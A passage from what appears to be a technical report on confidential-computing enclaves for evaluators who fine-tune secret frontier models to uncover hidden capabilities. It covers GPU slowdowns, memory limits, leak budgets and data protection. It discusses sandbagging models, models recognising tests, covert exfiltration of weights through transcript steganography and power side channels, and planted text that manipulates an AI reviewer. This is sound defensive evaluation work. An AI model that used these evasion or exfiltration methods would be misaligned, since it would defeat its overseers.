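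A bigger confidential machine would avoid most of this. Eight B300s have about 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough to train an adapter for GLM-5.1 without compressing its weights. Yin and Wang measured 510 gigabytes per second between two B300s in one enclave, but a bug in the host's software kept them from testing computation on all eight together. In January 2026, Nvidia announced that confidential mode on its next-generation Vera Rubin NVL72 would cover a whole rack of 72 GPUs, including the NVLink connections between them. At 288 gigabytes per GPU, a rack has about 20.7 terabytes, so it could fit full fine-tuning of a 744-billion-parameter model. None of the studies described above tested such a rack.

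### Tools that turn off CUDA graphs

A processor normally sends its GPU hundreds of small commands to produce one token. A technique called CUDA graphs records the sequence once and replays it with a single command. This saves time on any machine, but it saves more time in confidential mode because every command crosses an encrypted link. Asad and Grunseid measured an extra 12 microseconds per command on one B200. Their simple test program took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode without CUDA graphs, but only 1.04 times as long with them.

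Some evaluation tools prevent this technique from working. For example, vllm-lens, which Pour Demain attached to GLM-5.1, uses small pieces of Python code called hooks to copy out each layer's internal states. A replayed recording skips the hooks, so the tool has to turn CUDA graphs off. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that, with CUDA graphs off, confidential mode slowed GLM-5.1 by 33.4% and what seems to be another setup by 38.3%. With CUDA graphs on and no hooks, the slowdown for GLM-5.1 was 6.7%.

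The hooks' own code caused little of the slowdown, which was still 33.1% in the second setup when the model ran without either hooks or CUDA graphs. The percentages also leave out the time added by losing CUDA graphs in normal mode. In that setup, a test that took 0.445 seconds with CUDA graphs took 1.567 seconds with the hooks in normal mode and 2.168 seconds in confidential mode, nearly five times the original. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning CUDA graphs off only for the layers that the evaluator wants to observe.

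Training programs often run without CUDA graphs too, but a training step usually involves much more arithmetic per command. For example, an extra 12 microseconds on each of 10,000 commands would add 0.12 seconds, which is less than 1% of a 14-second step but 24% of a half-second step. An evaluator with only a few demonstrations will have short steps, but the whole run will also be short.

Confidential mode makes problems like this harder to find. Asad and Grunseid explain that Nvidia disables detailed GPU timing and profiling so that nobody can use them to infer what is in protected memory. Leftover state from earlier programs can also slow a GPU down. One of their early tests showed a 16% performance loss, which fell to 2% after a reboot.

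### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, generating answers usually takes much longer than training on them. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs*, a company blog post, reports that generation often takes more than 90% of the running time. The 10 to 13% training slowdown therefore matters less here than generation speed.

Measurements of how much confidential mode slows a GPU vary widely. In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter model on one H200. Confidential mode cut throughput by 63% when the model handled one request at a time and by 35% when it handled 64. Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 34 to 39% with a standard version of SGLang, a program for running language models. After they changed how the program copies finished tokens back to the CPU, the loss for another model on one GPU fell below 1%. On eight GPUs with suitable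 settings, it was about 3%.

Turning off one setting in the popular program vLLM can also help. vLLM normally prepares the next step while it copies out the results of the last one. In confidential mode these transfers have to wait for each other, so the overlap wastes time. Yin and Wang measured 4,522 tokens per second on a B300 in normal mode and 3,550 in confidential mode. Turning the overlap off raised the confidential figure to 4,104.

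If generation takes a share g of the normal running time and loses a fraction l of its speed, and training becomes slower by s, the whole run takes

T = g/(1 − l) + (1 − g)(1 + s)

times as long. With g at 0.9 and s at 13%, a 3% loss in generation speed makes the run about 4% longer. A 39% loss makes it 59% longer. Well-configured generation software is therefore worth much more than faster training.

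Generation time depends far more on the length of the solutions than on confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture of experts with 229 billion parameters, on eight B200s and got 6,042 tokens per second in normal mode and 5,717 in confidential mode. The expert-iteration runs described earlier used 32,000 solutions. At those speeds, generating them would take about 88 minutes in normal mode and 93 minutes in confidential mode if each solution had 1,000 tokens, or about 29 and 31 hours if each contained 20,000 tokens of reasoning.

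Switching between generation and training can also waste time. Many systems use separate programs for the two, and the generating program needs the new weights after each round. If it reloads the whole model through the CPU, all the weights cross the slow PCIe path each time. Yin and Wang took 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model with vLLM's standard loader, and 8.4 seconds after they rewrote the loader to use several secure channels at once. Over fifty rounds, loading would take about four hours with the standard loader and seven minutes with the rewritten one. In a LoRA session, the generating program can keep the model's original weights in GPU memory and load only the new adapter.

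The comparison model raises the same issue. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested one H100 that switched repeatedly between several small models. Throughput was 45 to 70% higher in normal mode than in confidential mode, mainly because encryption slowed model loading. The evaluator should finish all runs on the suspect model before loading the comparison model, or keep both in memory if they fit.

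### What is practical now

Memory is the main limit on which models an evaluator can train. The next table shows the estimated largest model that would fit with a third of GPU memory left free for intermediate results. The estimates assume 183 gigabytes of memory per B200 and one adapter parameter for every 256 model parameters.

| Method | Bytes per model parameter | One B200 | Eight B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
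| Full fine-tuning | 16 | 8 billion parameters | 61 billion |
| LoRA, 16-bit weights | 2.06 | 59 billion | 470 billion |
| LoRA, 8-bit weights | 1.06 | 115 billion | 920 billion |
| LoRA, 4-bit weights | 0.56 | 217 billion | 1,700 billion |

Supervised fine-tuning with LoRA is the most practical method. It allows a model of GLM-5.1's size to be fine-tuned on one machine, and it seems to recover hidden abilities about as well as full fine-tuning. A 13% slowdown would add about eight minutes to a one-hour run, so the evaluator would still have time to repeat it several times with different settings.

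Reinforcement learning with LoRA should be possible on the same machine for somewhat smaller models, because generating many answers at once takes extra memory. This kind of training also needs generation software adapted to confidential mode, and tasks with long answers could occupy the machine for days. Full fine-tuning is realistic for models up to about 60 billion parameters on eight B200s. For larger models, the evaluator would need several confidential machines or one of the new racks.

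These size limits are calculated estimates. Asad and Grunseid's largest confidential training run used a model of about 43 billion parameters, and Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1 but did not train it. The first attempt to train a model as large as GLM-5.1 in an enclave would probably run into software problems that the estimates leave out, so the two sides should rehearse with an open model before the developer loads its own.

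## Keeping the evaluator's data from the developer

An evaluator may want to hide four things from the developer: its test tasks, its scoring program, its demonstrations, and which ability it is testing. Some of these would do much more damage than others if they leaked.

### What would do the most harm

| Secret | What a developer could do with it | Cost of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | Train later models to fail or pass them | High, because experts must write new tasks and old scores no longer compare |
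| Scoring program | Train a model against it until the score comes out as the developer likes | Fairly high |
| Demonstrations | Train a model to do badly on similar tasks, or misuse the attacks | Low for a handful, high for several hundred |
| The ability under test | Before the session, hide or remove that ability | None, since the published result usually reveals it |

The evaluator's first priority is to protect the test tasks, because it wants to reuse them on the next model. Tasks can leak without any bad intent. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in the training data of about half of the 31 models it examined.

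Demonstrations are easier to replace, because one to sixteen worked solutions are often enough for tasks with long answers. The evaluator can write new ones for each session and assume that the old ones are no longer secret. It should write them separately instead of taking them from its 50 test tasks, so that a leak doesn't also expose part of the test. Worked cyberattacks still need protection after the session, because they are dangerous no matter who has them.

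The evaluator needs to hide which ability is being tested only until the enclave has hashed the developer's weights, after which the developer can no longer swap the model. Hiding it even that long may be difficult in reinforcement learning, because a developer who has to approve a sandbox with practice targets for exploits will guess what is being tested.

### Logs, crashes and scores

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a guide to running models in enclaves, recommends that data owners be able to check that nobody saves, copies or logs their data in a way that allows later access. Training programs log a great deal, and one that fails may print the example that caused the problem, so a single error message could contain a whole demonstration.

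The software should encrypt detailed logs for the evaluator and send the developer only an error code from a fixed list. With 16 possible codes, the developer learns at most 4 bits from a failure. The evaluator's logs also need limits, since they could contain the developer's secrets.

The time of a crash can carry information too. If the developer's hidden code can crash the run at any one of 1,024 training steps, it can leak up to 10 bits about the evaluator's data. The enclave can prevent this by staying on until the agreed end of the session and reporting the failure only then.

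The scores reveal little about the evaluator's data. A score on 34 test tasks has 35 possible values, or about 5 bits, so the scores before and after training carry about 10 bits in total. A 2,000-token demonstration takes up about 34,000 bits at 17 bits per token. Even a score rigged to leak the demonstration could not carry much of it, although one bit is enough to reveal whether the test is about cyberattacks or biology.

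Repeated sessions are riskier because a developer could submit a version of its model that cannot attack databases and see how far the score falls. If the model solves nine fewer tasks, about nine of the tasks probably involve databases. The evaluator can limit the number of sessions, tell the developer only whether the gain passed an agreed threshold, or ask for a release rule that sends the developer no result.

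### What the host can see from outside

Encryption hides the data's content but not its size or the timing of transfers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss such side channels only in general terms, and their guide doesn't cover fine-tuning, so the following is mostly inference.

The size of the upload shows roughly how many demonstrations it contains, since 16 demonstrations of 2,000 tokens each take up about 128 kilobytes and 512 take up about 4 megabytes. The length of the run and the GPUs' power use would probably show whether the evaluator is using demonstrations or reinforcement learning, which spends most of its time generating answers. A host that watches the encrypted traffic between processor and GPU might also be able to estimate how long the answers are, and so tell a multiple-choice test from a hacking exercise. None of this would reveal the wording of a task.

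A leak is a much more serious risk if the developer is also the host, because the developer's hidden code could then send signals on purpose. Suppose the code makes the GPUs slightly busier or less busy once a second, and the host reads the difference from the power meter. An eight-hour session could carry 28,800 bits, or about 1,700 tokens, most of a demonstration. Cutting the enclave off from the network would not prevent this.

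Fixed upload sizes and session lengths remove most of the accidental clues. The evaluator can pad every upload to 10 megabytes, and the two sides can book eight hours whatever the evaluator plans to do. The software would fill any leftover time with dummy training on public data. An evaluator who needed only one hour would waste 56 GPU-hours on a machine with eight GPUs, but most evaluators would use much of the slot for repeat runs. Clues from power use are harder to remove, so the host should be a company that has no reason to pass its power readings to the developer.

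### What a trained adapter gives away

The adapter is the largest possible leak. The matrix B in a LoRA adapter normally starts at zero. After one step of simple gradient descent with learning rate η, it becomes

B = −η Σₜ gₜ(Axₜ)ᵀ

where xₜ and gₜ are the layer's input and the gradient at its output for token t. With only one token, every nonzero row of B would be a multiple of Ax, which depends on the text. A developer could run a guessed text through its own model and see whether the numbers match. Real training mixes thousands of tokens over many steps, which makes this much harder, but every change to the adapter still comes from the evaluator's data. There is also plenty of room for that data. The adapter for a single 8,192 by 8,192 matrix takes up about half a megabyte, four times as much as the sixteen demonstrations.

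The easiest thing to learn from a fine-tuned model is whether a particular text was in its training data, which researchers call membership inference. Ran, He and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Leak*, tested fifteen ways to do this on models trained with LoRA. Several of them compare the fine-tuned model with the original. In its simplest form, the comparison is

D(x) = L_original(x) − L_tuned(x)

where L is the model's error on text x. A large drop suggests that x was in the training data.

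Ran and colleagues measured each attack by its AUC, the probability that it scores a text from the training data higher than a text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. They trained Llama-2 7B on 8,000 medical exam questions or on 10,000 examples from other datasets. After three passes through the data, the best attacks reached 0.72 to 0.78 when the attacker could compare the trained model with the original, and 0.69 to 0.74 otherwise. After ten passes, the best AUC came close to 1.

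The developer always has the original model. An evaluator using Greenblatt and colleagues' method would also train on a single demonstration hundreds of times. Ran and colleagues did not test datasets this small, but they found that leakage grows with the gap between how well a model fits its training examples and how well it fits new text. By that measure, this training is close to the worst case.

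Membership inference can only confirm a guess, and a developer is unlikely to guess an expert's new exploit word for word. But the developer could check whether published exploits were in the evaluator's fine-tuning data. It could also compare how far the model's error had dropped on texts about different subjects, which would probably show which ability the evaluator was testing.

Other attacks recover text that the attacker has never seen. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) considers an attacker who knows either the questions or the answers in the training data and tries to recover the rest. Access to the true original model makes the attack stronger.

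*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies an attack by a dishonest model supplier. Before releasing a model, the supplier trains it to repeat questions from its training data when given a special instruction. After somebody else fine-tunes the model on private data, the supplier sends the instruction and the model repeats the private questions. The attack recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 questions word for word, and 94.9% when the attacker knew which words the questions began with. On one 7-billion-parameter model, it recovered 39.6%, compared with 9.1% without the planted behaviour. Larger models leaked more, and extra passes through the data could make the leak worse.

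This attack works because many training programs teach the model to predict the questions as well as the answers. The evaluator supplies the loss function in an enclave session, so it can count only errors on the answers. That should protect the questions, but the model still has to learn the worked attacks.

Malicious training code is a greater threat. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) hid an attack in the code that defines a model's architecture. During training, which ran without a network connection, the code searched for secrets such as passwords and made the model memorise them, so that the attacker could recover them later by querying the model. When a 3-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned with LoRA, the attacker recovered over 98% of the planted secrets exactly.

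The attack made training 13.8% slower but barely changed the error the victim saw. Four code-scanning tools raised no alerts, and two AI models missed the attack in all 30 reviews. Li and colleagues point out that sandboxes don't inspect the permitted arithmetic inside a model. An allow-list for the developer's hidden code would probably miss such an attack for the same reason. The secrets in these tests were short strings, but a demonstration may be several pages long, so the success rate might be different for demonstrations.

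All of these attacks need the adapter or answers from the fine-tuned model, so if a session gives the developer neither, it matters little how much the model has memorised. *ObfuscaTune* (Mendes, Frikha and colleagues, 2024), an earlier design for fine-tuning one party's secret model on another's secret data, lacks this protection. It scrambles most of the model's weights and processes them outside the enclave, but it leaves the LoRA adapter outside as well. Mendes and colleagues tested the design on GPT-2, with a second GPU standing in for the enclave, and did not examine what somebody could learn from the adapter.

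### Checkpoints and deletion

Training programs save checkpoints, which are copies of the adapter and the data needed to continue training. A checkpoint can leak everything the final adapter can, and a series of them also shows how the adapter changed. The enclave can encrypt checkpoints and its other files with a key that is lost when the enclave stops.

The host can still keep the encrypted files. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of attackers who steal encrypted model weights and store them until someone finds a way to decrypt them, and the same could happen to a checkpoint. For a one-hour run, it is safer to keep checkpoints in the enclave's memory and write nothing to disk, although the evaluator could lose up to an hour of work if the machine fails.

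A key that dies with the enclave also makes the checkpoints useless after a crash, when they would be most helpful. That matters for reinforcement learning runs that take a day or more. The enclave could instead make two random keys, k_D and k_E, give one to each side, and encrypt the checkpoints with

k = k_D ⊕ k_E

where ⊕ combines the two bit by bit. Neither half reveals anything about k. After a crash, both sides would check the new enclave and send it their halves. When the session ends, the evaluator destroys its own half and no longer has to trust the developer to delete anything.

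Attestation can support a promise to delete the adapter, but it cannot prove that no copy exists. It shows that the enclave loaded a program with a deletion step and no command for exporting the adapter. The program can also sign a statement when it reaches the deletion step. If a flaw in the program had already leaked the adapter, the attestation report and the signed statement would still be valid.

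Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that an attacker can monitor an enclave in debug mode, so the evaluator must also check for this mode and should refuse to send data if it is on. They add that a cloud operator's controls may let it duplicate or reconfigure services, so the agreed software should not let anyone move a running session to another machine.

The hardware does not encrypt GPU memory, so destroying the processor's key leaves an adapter stored there readable. The agreed program should therefore overwrite that memory before shutting down. If the host stops the enclave first, the evaluator has to rely on the GPU to clear its memory before anyone else can use the GPU.

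### Differential privacy with very few examples

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the result, usually by adding random noise during training. It could protect the evaluator even if the adapter got out. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set of possible results O,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

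A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure.

With a single demonstration, D and D′ have nothing in common, so the definition requires training on an expert's cyberattack and training on a cake recipe to have similar results. Suppose the cyberattack has a 90% chance of unlocking the model's hidden skill. With ε at 1, and ignoring δ, the recipe must have at least a 33% chance of doing so, and the evaluator could learn almost nothing from the session. With ε at 8, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of almost 3,000, so the training could work, but the protection would be weak. A developer with 1,000 equally likely guesses at the demonstration could become up to 75% sure of the right one.

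More demonstrations help because the noise can hide each one among the others. The usual method shortens any gradient above a fixed length, adds up the gradients from all the demonstrations and adds noise to every trained number. If each step uses all n demonstrations and the adapter has d trained numbers, then for ε = 4 and δ = 0.00001 the ratio of total noise to the largest possible signal is about

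2.2 × √d / n

The number of training steps cancels out of this ratio because a longer run needs more noise at each step. The table gives the ratio for three adapter sizes.

| Demonstrations | 200 trained numbers | One large matrix at rank 16 (262,144) | Adapter for a model of GLM-5.1's size (2.9 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 1,100 | 120,000 |
| 16 | 1.9 | 70 | 7,400 |
| 256 | 0.12 | 4.4 | 460 |
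| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.11 | 12 |

A ratio above 1 does not always ruin the training, since much of the noise may hardly affect the model's answers. But with a ratio in the thousands, training an ordinary adapter on sixteen demonstrations is unlikely to work. A few hundred demonstrations might work with a tiny adapter. In the RoBERTa experiment described earlier, training 200 numbers was enough for one task, but it is unclear whether training so few could expose a frontier model's hidden capabilities.

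Even with large datasets, differential privacy makes fine-tuning slower and less effective. When Ran and colleagues used it, the best attacks did little better than guessing. But with ε at 1, the error on new medical questions rose from 0.950 to 1.134, and training took 7 to 31 times as long across the three datasets. Li and colleagues stopped their own attack completely with ε at 4, but lost over half of the model's gain from fine-tuning.

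Choosing a large ε to avoid these drawbacks is risky when the developer may be dishonest. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered the weights of pretrained models so that fine-tuning would store individual training examples in them. A similar attack on models trained with differential privacy leaked almost as much as the mathematical limit allows. Practitioners often assume that real leaks stay far below that limit, and some have used an ε above 9. Feng and Tramèr tested full fine-tuning of small classifiers, not LoRA, but their warning about large values of ε probably applies here too.

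The developer's code must not control the noise either, because hostile model code could switch it off, as Li and colleagues note. The program that both sides have read should shorten the gradients and add the noise. The developer's code must also start afresh for each demonstration. Otherwise it could remember one demonstration and put traces of it into the gradients of all the others, which would break the guarantee.

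Adding noise to the released score sacrifices much less accuracy. If the developer's code treats each test task separately, replacing one task changes the number solved by at most one. Random noise with a typical size of 1.4 tasks then protects each task at ε = 1. On 34 test tasks, that is about 4 percentage points, which would hardly obscure a large gain. The noise would not protect the demonstrations, because changing one of them can affect the result on every test task.

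## Keeping weights and adapters from the evaluator

A developer risks more when an evaluator trains its model than when the evaluator only asks the model questions. An evaluator asking questions sees only the model's answers. During training, the evaluator's scoring program and loss function run on the same machine as the weights, and the process produces gradients, which depend on those weights. The evaluator also chooses what the model learns to output, so under a careless release rule it could train the model to recite a secret.

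Even question-and-answer access can leak some of a model's weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used ordinary API access to recover the last weight matrix of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo (the number of values that represent each token inside the model). That matrix is only a small part of a model, but gradients can reveal much more per query.

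### What gradients reveal

In the toy house-price model from the first section, the gradient of the price with respect to floor area is the weight itself, 3,000, so one gradient query reveals it exactly. Someone who could query only prices would need two answers. The gap widens as models grow. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) points out that a single gradient reveals every weight of a linear model, however many it has. It also proves that an attacker can copy a simple two-layer network with h hidden units after about h log h gradient queries.

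Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use such information. In one experiment on handwritten digits, a copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, while an attacker who saw only the model's answers needed 1,000. The advantage was smaller in a later study of photographs, where gradients cut the number of queries from 20 million to 2.5 million. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that a service that hides its weights can still reveal almost as much as if it had shown them. Both experiments used small image classifiers, so the figures are a poor guide to how many queries a large language model would take.

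These studies used gradients with respect to the model's input, which Pour Demain's enclave design would let an evaluator compute. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights. For a layer that computes y = Wx, with g as the gradient of the error at its output,

∂L/∂W = g xᵀ

This is an outer product, which multiplies every number in g by every number in x. If g is (3, −1) and x is (2, 1), the gradient has the rows (6, 3) and (−2, −1). W does not appear in the gradient, but each row is a multiple of x and each column is a multiple of g, so anyone who sees the gradient can work out the layer's input and its error, apart from their scale.

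Gradients from neighbouring layers could then reveal W. In a simplified network, the output of one layer is the input of the next, so the two gradients together show what W received and what it produced. If W is 8,192 by 8,192, about 8,192 sufficiently different tokens would be enough to solve for it, up to an overall scale. Five demonstrations of 2,000 tokens each contain 10,000 tokens. The calculation is much harder in practice, because real models put other operations between the layers and training programs normally add up the gradients of many tokens. Still, a developer should guard the gradients of single tokens as carefully as the weights.

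The evaluator does not need to see the model's weights or the adapter, because the program that both sides have read can update the adapter without showing either to anyone. The evaluator's scoring program needs only the text of each answer and should return only a score from an agreed range. A custom loss function also needs the model's probabilities for each possible next token, but it should have no way to store them after calculating the error.

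### What an adapter is worth without the model

A LoRA adapter reveals less than full gradients would. The gradient for B, g(Ax)ᵀ, contains the layer's input x only as Ax, which at rank 16 has 16 numbers instead of 8,192. The finished adapter has one number for every 256 in the weight matrix W, so a single adapter cannot contain W.

Releasing a series of adapters is riskier than releasing one. Together, 256 adapters hold as many numbers as W. Greenblatt and colleagues sometimes trained on a single demonstration 1,024 times, and saving the adapter after every pass would produce four times as many numbers as W has. Many of those numbers would be redundant, but a developer who agreed to release the final adapter should still refuse to release the intermediate ones.

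An adapter's dimensions also reveal the model's width and number of layers. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that even the size of the weights or of the serving code can be highly sensitive. The developer can avoid this leak by having its own code attach the adapter, so that the evaluator can ask for "rank 16 on every layer" without learning how many layers there are.

An adapter is a correction to one particular set of weights. It can't be added to a model whose matrices have different dimensions, and it will probably do nothing useful if the dimensions match but the weights differ.

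TinyLoRA is an extreme case. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, built adapters of the form

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

where U, Σ and V are factors of W itself, the P matrices are random and fixed, and training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, on mathematics. Its average score on six tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with just 13 trained numbers, against 55.2% when training changed all 7.6 billion. Thirteen numbers at two bytes each take up 26 bytes and delivered about two-thirds of the gain. The same technique can go down to a single number, as *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out.

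Without W, nobody can calculate U, Σ and V, so the 26 bytes are useless. The adapter becomes useful if the weights leak, as LLaMA's did, if the developer later publishes them, or if the secret model is a lightly altered public one, as Cedar was. Anyone with both files could then immediately use an adapter that unlocks cyberattacks. But someone with the weights could probably train a similar adapter from a few good demonstrations, so stealing one would mostly save them the work of writing the demonstrations.

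### A leak budget

The two sides can agree on a leak budget, an upper limit on how many bits leave the enclave. GLM-5.2 is a suitable example. It has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for any one token, according to vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026). The table compares what a thief might want with what a session might release.

| Item | Bits |
|---|---|
| All the weights, at 8 bits each | 6 trillion |
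| All the weights, compressed to 1 bit each | 744 billion |
| Adapter with one number for every 256 weights, at 16 bits | 47 billion |
| **1,000 transcripts of 2,000 tokens, at 17 bits per token** | **34 million** |
| Adapter with a million numbers, at 16 bits | 16 million |
| **1,000 scores, at 10 bits each** | **10,000** |
| Adapter with 13 numbers, at 16 bits | 208 |

The rows in bold are releases. The figure of 17 bits per token is a maximum, enough to pick any one of 131,072 tokens.

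A thief would need about 175 million transcripts to smuggle out the uncompressed weights. Compression would reduce that number considerably. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) shrank a 1.5-billion-parameter model to about a sixteenth of its original size, or roughly 1 bit per parameter, with little loss of performance. They suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink by a factor of 160. Even if that worked on GLM-5.2, the thief would need more than two million transcripts, so the weights are fairly safe under any release rule that limits transcripts to thousands.

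Adapters are harder to keep in. A thousand transcripts can hold two copies of an adapter with a million numbers, and 21 scores can hold the 13-number one. Morris and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning for the same performance. An adapter that much larger than the 13-number one would take 20,000 to 200,000 bits, which is too many for the scores but fits easily in the transcripts. A leak budget therefore cannot guarantee that a small adapter stays in, so the session has to deny the evaluator's code access to the adapter's numbers.

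In practice, transcripts would carry fewer than 17 bits per token, because text that used the full capacity would look like gibberish. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that the best methods can hide almost as much data in a text as its entropy, meaning the model's uncertainty about each next token. If entropy averages 1 bit per token, the thousand transcripts could hide about 2 million bits. Their defence reruns the model with the same random seed and checks whether an honest run would have chosen the same tokens. On a 30-billion-parameter model, it cut the information an attacker could extract to less than 0.5%.

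Rinberg and colleagues say that the defence cannot stop a model that reveals its weights as intended behaviour. This matters in an elicitation session because the evaluator decides what the model learns. The evaluator's code might turn gradients into text, add the text to the demonstrations and train the model to repeat it. The secret would then be part of the model's normal output, and a rerun would match. The enclave already hashes the demonstrations before training starts, so it can block this by rejecting any that the evaluator's code creates later.

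The count should also cover every session on the same model, since ten sessions of 100 transcripts release as much as one session of 1,000.

### What a rival can learn by imitation

Counting the bits that leave the session does not limit what the evaluator can learn by imitating the model's answers. An evaluator at a rival AI company already has a capable model. If the session releases a thousand transcripts of the developer's model carrying out difficult cyberattacks, the rival can train its own model on them. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a thousand examples are enough to teach reasoning by supervised fine-tuning.

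A small set of problems may be enough to copy a model's behaviour in favourable conditions. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes adapters with 0.27% to 0.49% as many parameters as the model, trained on 100 problems to imitate a model trained with reinforcement learning. They matched its accuracy on two mathematics tests. But each adapter started from the same base model as the model it imitated, and a rival would not have the developer's base model. Brown and colleagues note that copies trained on a model's answers usually perform significantly worse than the original.

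Training on the transcripts is therefore unlikely to reproduce the developer's model, though it might pass on the one skill they demonstrate. The transcripts' size in bits is a poor measure of this risk because the rival's own model already has most of the knowledge needed, and a 300-token description of a new kind of exploit could be worth more than a million bits of routine code. A contract that forbids training on the transcripts would help, as would a nonprofit evaluator with no competing model.

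### Release rules from strict to loose

The next table compares five release rules. The activation figure assumes the model from the section on confidential GPUs, with 80 layers and 8,192 two-byte numbers per token.

| What leaves the enclave | Maximum bits | What leaks | What the evaluator loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 | Whether the gain passed a threshold | The size of the gain, and any sign that the run went wrong |
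| Four scores, rounded to 10 points | 14 | Rough ability before and after training, for the suspect and a comparison model | Small differences |
| Learning curve of 1,000 points | 10,000 | How quickly the model learns | The reasons for a failure |
| Reviewed transcripts | 34,000 each | The elicited skill and the model's way of reasoning | Whatever the reviewers remove, and the internal states |
| Activations | 21 billion per transcript | Enough to help reconstruct whole layers | Very little |

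Rounding does no harm when the gain is large, but it can hide a smaller one. In the running example, the rival's model rises from 8% to 70% and the honest one from 8% to 20%, and the 50-point difference between their gains remains after rounding. Cedar's score rose from 37% to 54% on science questions, while the unmodified Llama's rose from 50% to 55%. Rounded to the nearest 10, both models gain 10 points, and the evidence of sandbagging disappears. The evaluator could ask for finer rounding, or have the enclave use the exact scores to compute the difference between the gains and a confidence interval for it, and release only those results.

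Learning curves help distinguish an unlocked skill from a newly learned one, but a few points work almost as well as a thousand. Scores after 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 demonstrations take only 60 bits at 10 bits each. The software can also calculate the excess description length inside the enclave and release that single number.

Raw activations are especially risky to release. Fewer than 300 transcripts' worth would contain as many bits as the weights of GLM-5.2, and they show each layer's inputs and outputs, which is what someone would need to copy it. But evaluators have good reason to want them. Apollo Research (2026) argues that models can recognise a test without mentioning it in their chains of thought, and that outside evaluators need white-box access to counter this. A compromise is to run the analysis in the enclave and release only the result, such as one number per transcript for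 how strongly the model seems to represent being tested. The controlled exit in *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* has a similar purpose.

Strict rules on what the evaluator can see make negative results much harder to interpret than positive ones. A jump in the score after training shows that the run worked, so "pass" may be all the evaluator needs to report. But if the score stays low, the evaluator cannot tell from "fail" whether the model lacks the skill or the training went wrong.

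### Fixing a run that nobody can see

Suppose the rival's model still solves only 4 of the 50 cyberattack tasks after training. It may lack the skill, but it may also be refusing, writing correct attacks in a format that the scoring program cannot read, or running out of space before it finishes. The learning rate may also have been too high and damaged the model. All of these produce the same score, but an evaluator who could read even a few transcripts would usually see the cause within minutes.

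Even with full access to its models, the blue team in the auditing game missed Oak. An evaluator who gets only one number back after each attempt would probably do worse. Several remedies could partly make up for the lost access.

**Rehearsal with a mock model.** Testing the code on the mock versions described earlier should catch crashes, missing files and most formatting errors before the session. But a mock that writes nonsense can't refuse a request or learn a skill, so the evaluator should also rehearse on an open model of similar size. Preferably, the evaluator will have password-locked that model itself, so that it knows how much ability its training should recover. Neither rehearsal will show how the secret model reacts to a particular learning rate or whether it refuses these tasks.

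**Automated sweeps.** A program can try many settings and keep the version that scores best on a separate set of questions. Because the best learning rate changes with adapter size, Morris and colleagues tried seven rates at each size and averaged the results over three random seeds. If a run takes an hour in normal mode and confidential mode adds 13%, the 21 runs for one adapter size take about 24 hours, or three of the eight-hour slots suggested earlier. Repeating runs protects well against random failures. If one run in five fails, as seemed to happen with Qwen3-32B, the chance that three in a row fail is under 1%. Repeats don't protect against a mistake that all the runs share, so if the scoring program misreads the model's answers, all 21 runs will fail.

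The enclave can also hold a second AI model, which both sides can inspect, to sort each transcript into one of eight categories, such as "refused", "wrong format", "cut off" and "sound plan, faulty code". Each label carries 3 bits, so releasing labels for a thousand transcripts reveals at most 3,000 bits, compared with 34 million for the transcripts themselves. Releasing only the total for each category leaks even less.

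The labels can be useful without being very accurate. If 600 of 1,000 answers are refusals and the reviewer mislabels 10% of all transcripts at random, it will still count between 540 and 580 refusals, and the evaluator will know what to fix. Memory should also be sufficient, since GLM-5.1 with 8-bit weights, its adapter and a 100-billion-parameter reviewer would together take up about 890 of the 1,464 gigabytes on eight B200s.

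The main weakness is that a transcript can contain text that manipulates the reviewer. A dishonest developer could train its model to add a sentence that makes the reviewer choose "lacks the skill", and because the reviewer is an open model, the developer could practise on its own copy. The enclave can make this harder by picking the reviewer at random from several models after the developer has committed to its weights. The evaluator can also mix in transcripts whose correct labels it knows. A reviewer much weaker than the suspect may misunderstand an advanced attack, so the evaluator should rely more on simple labels such as "refused" than on judgements of skill.

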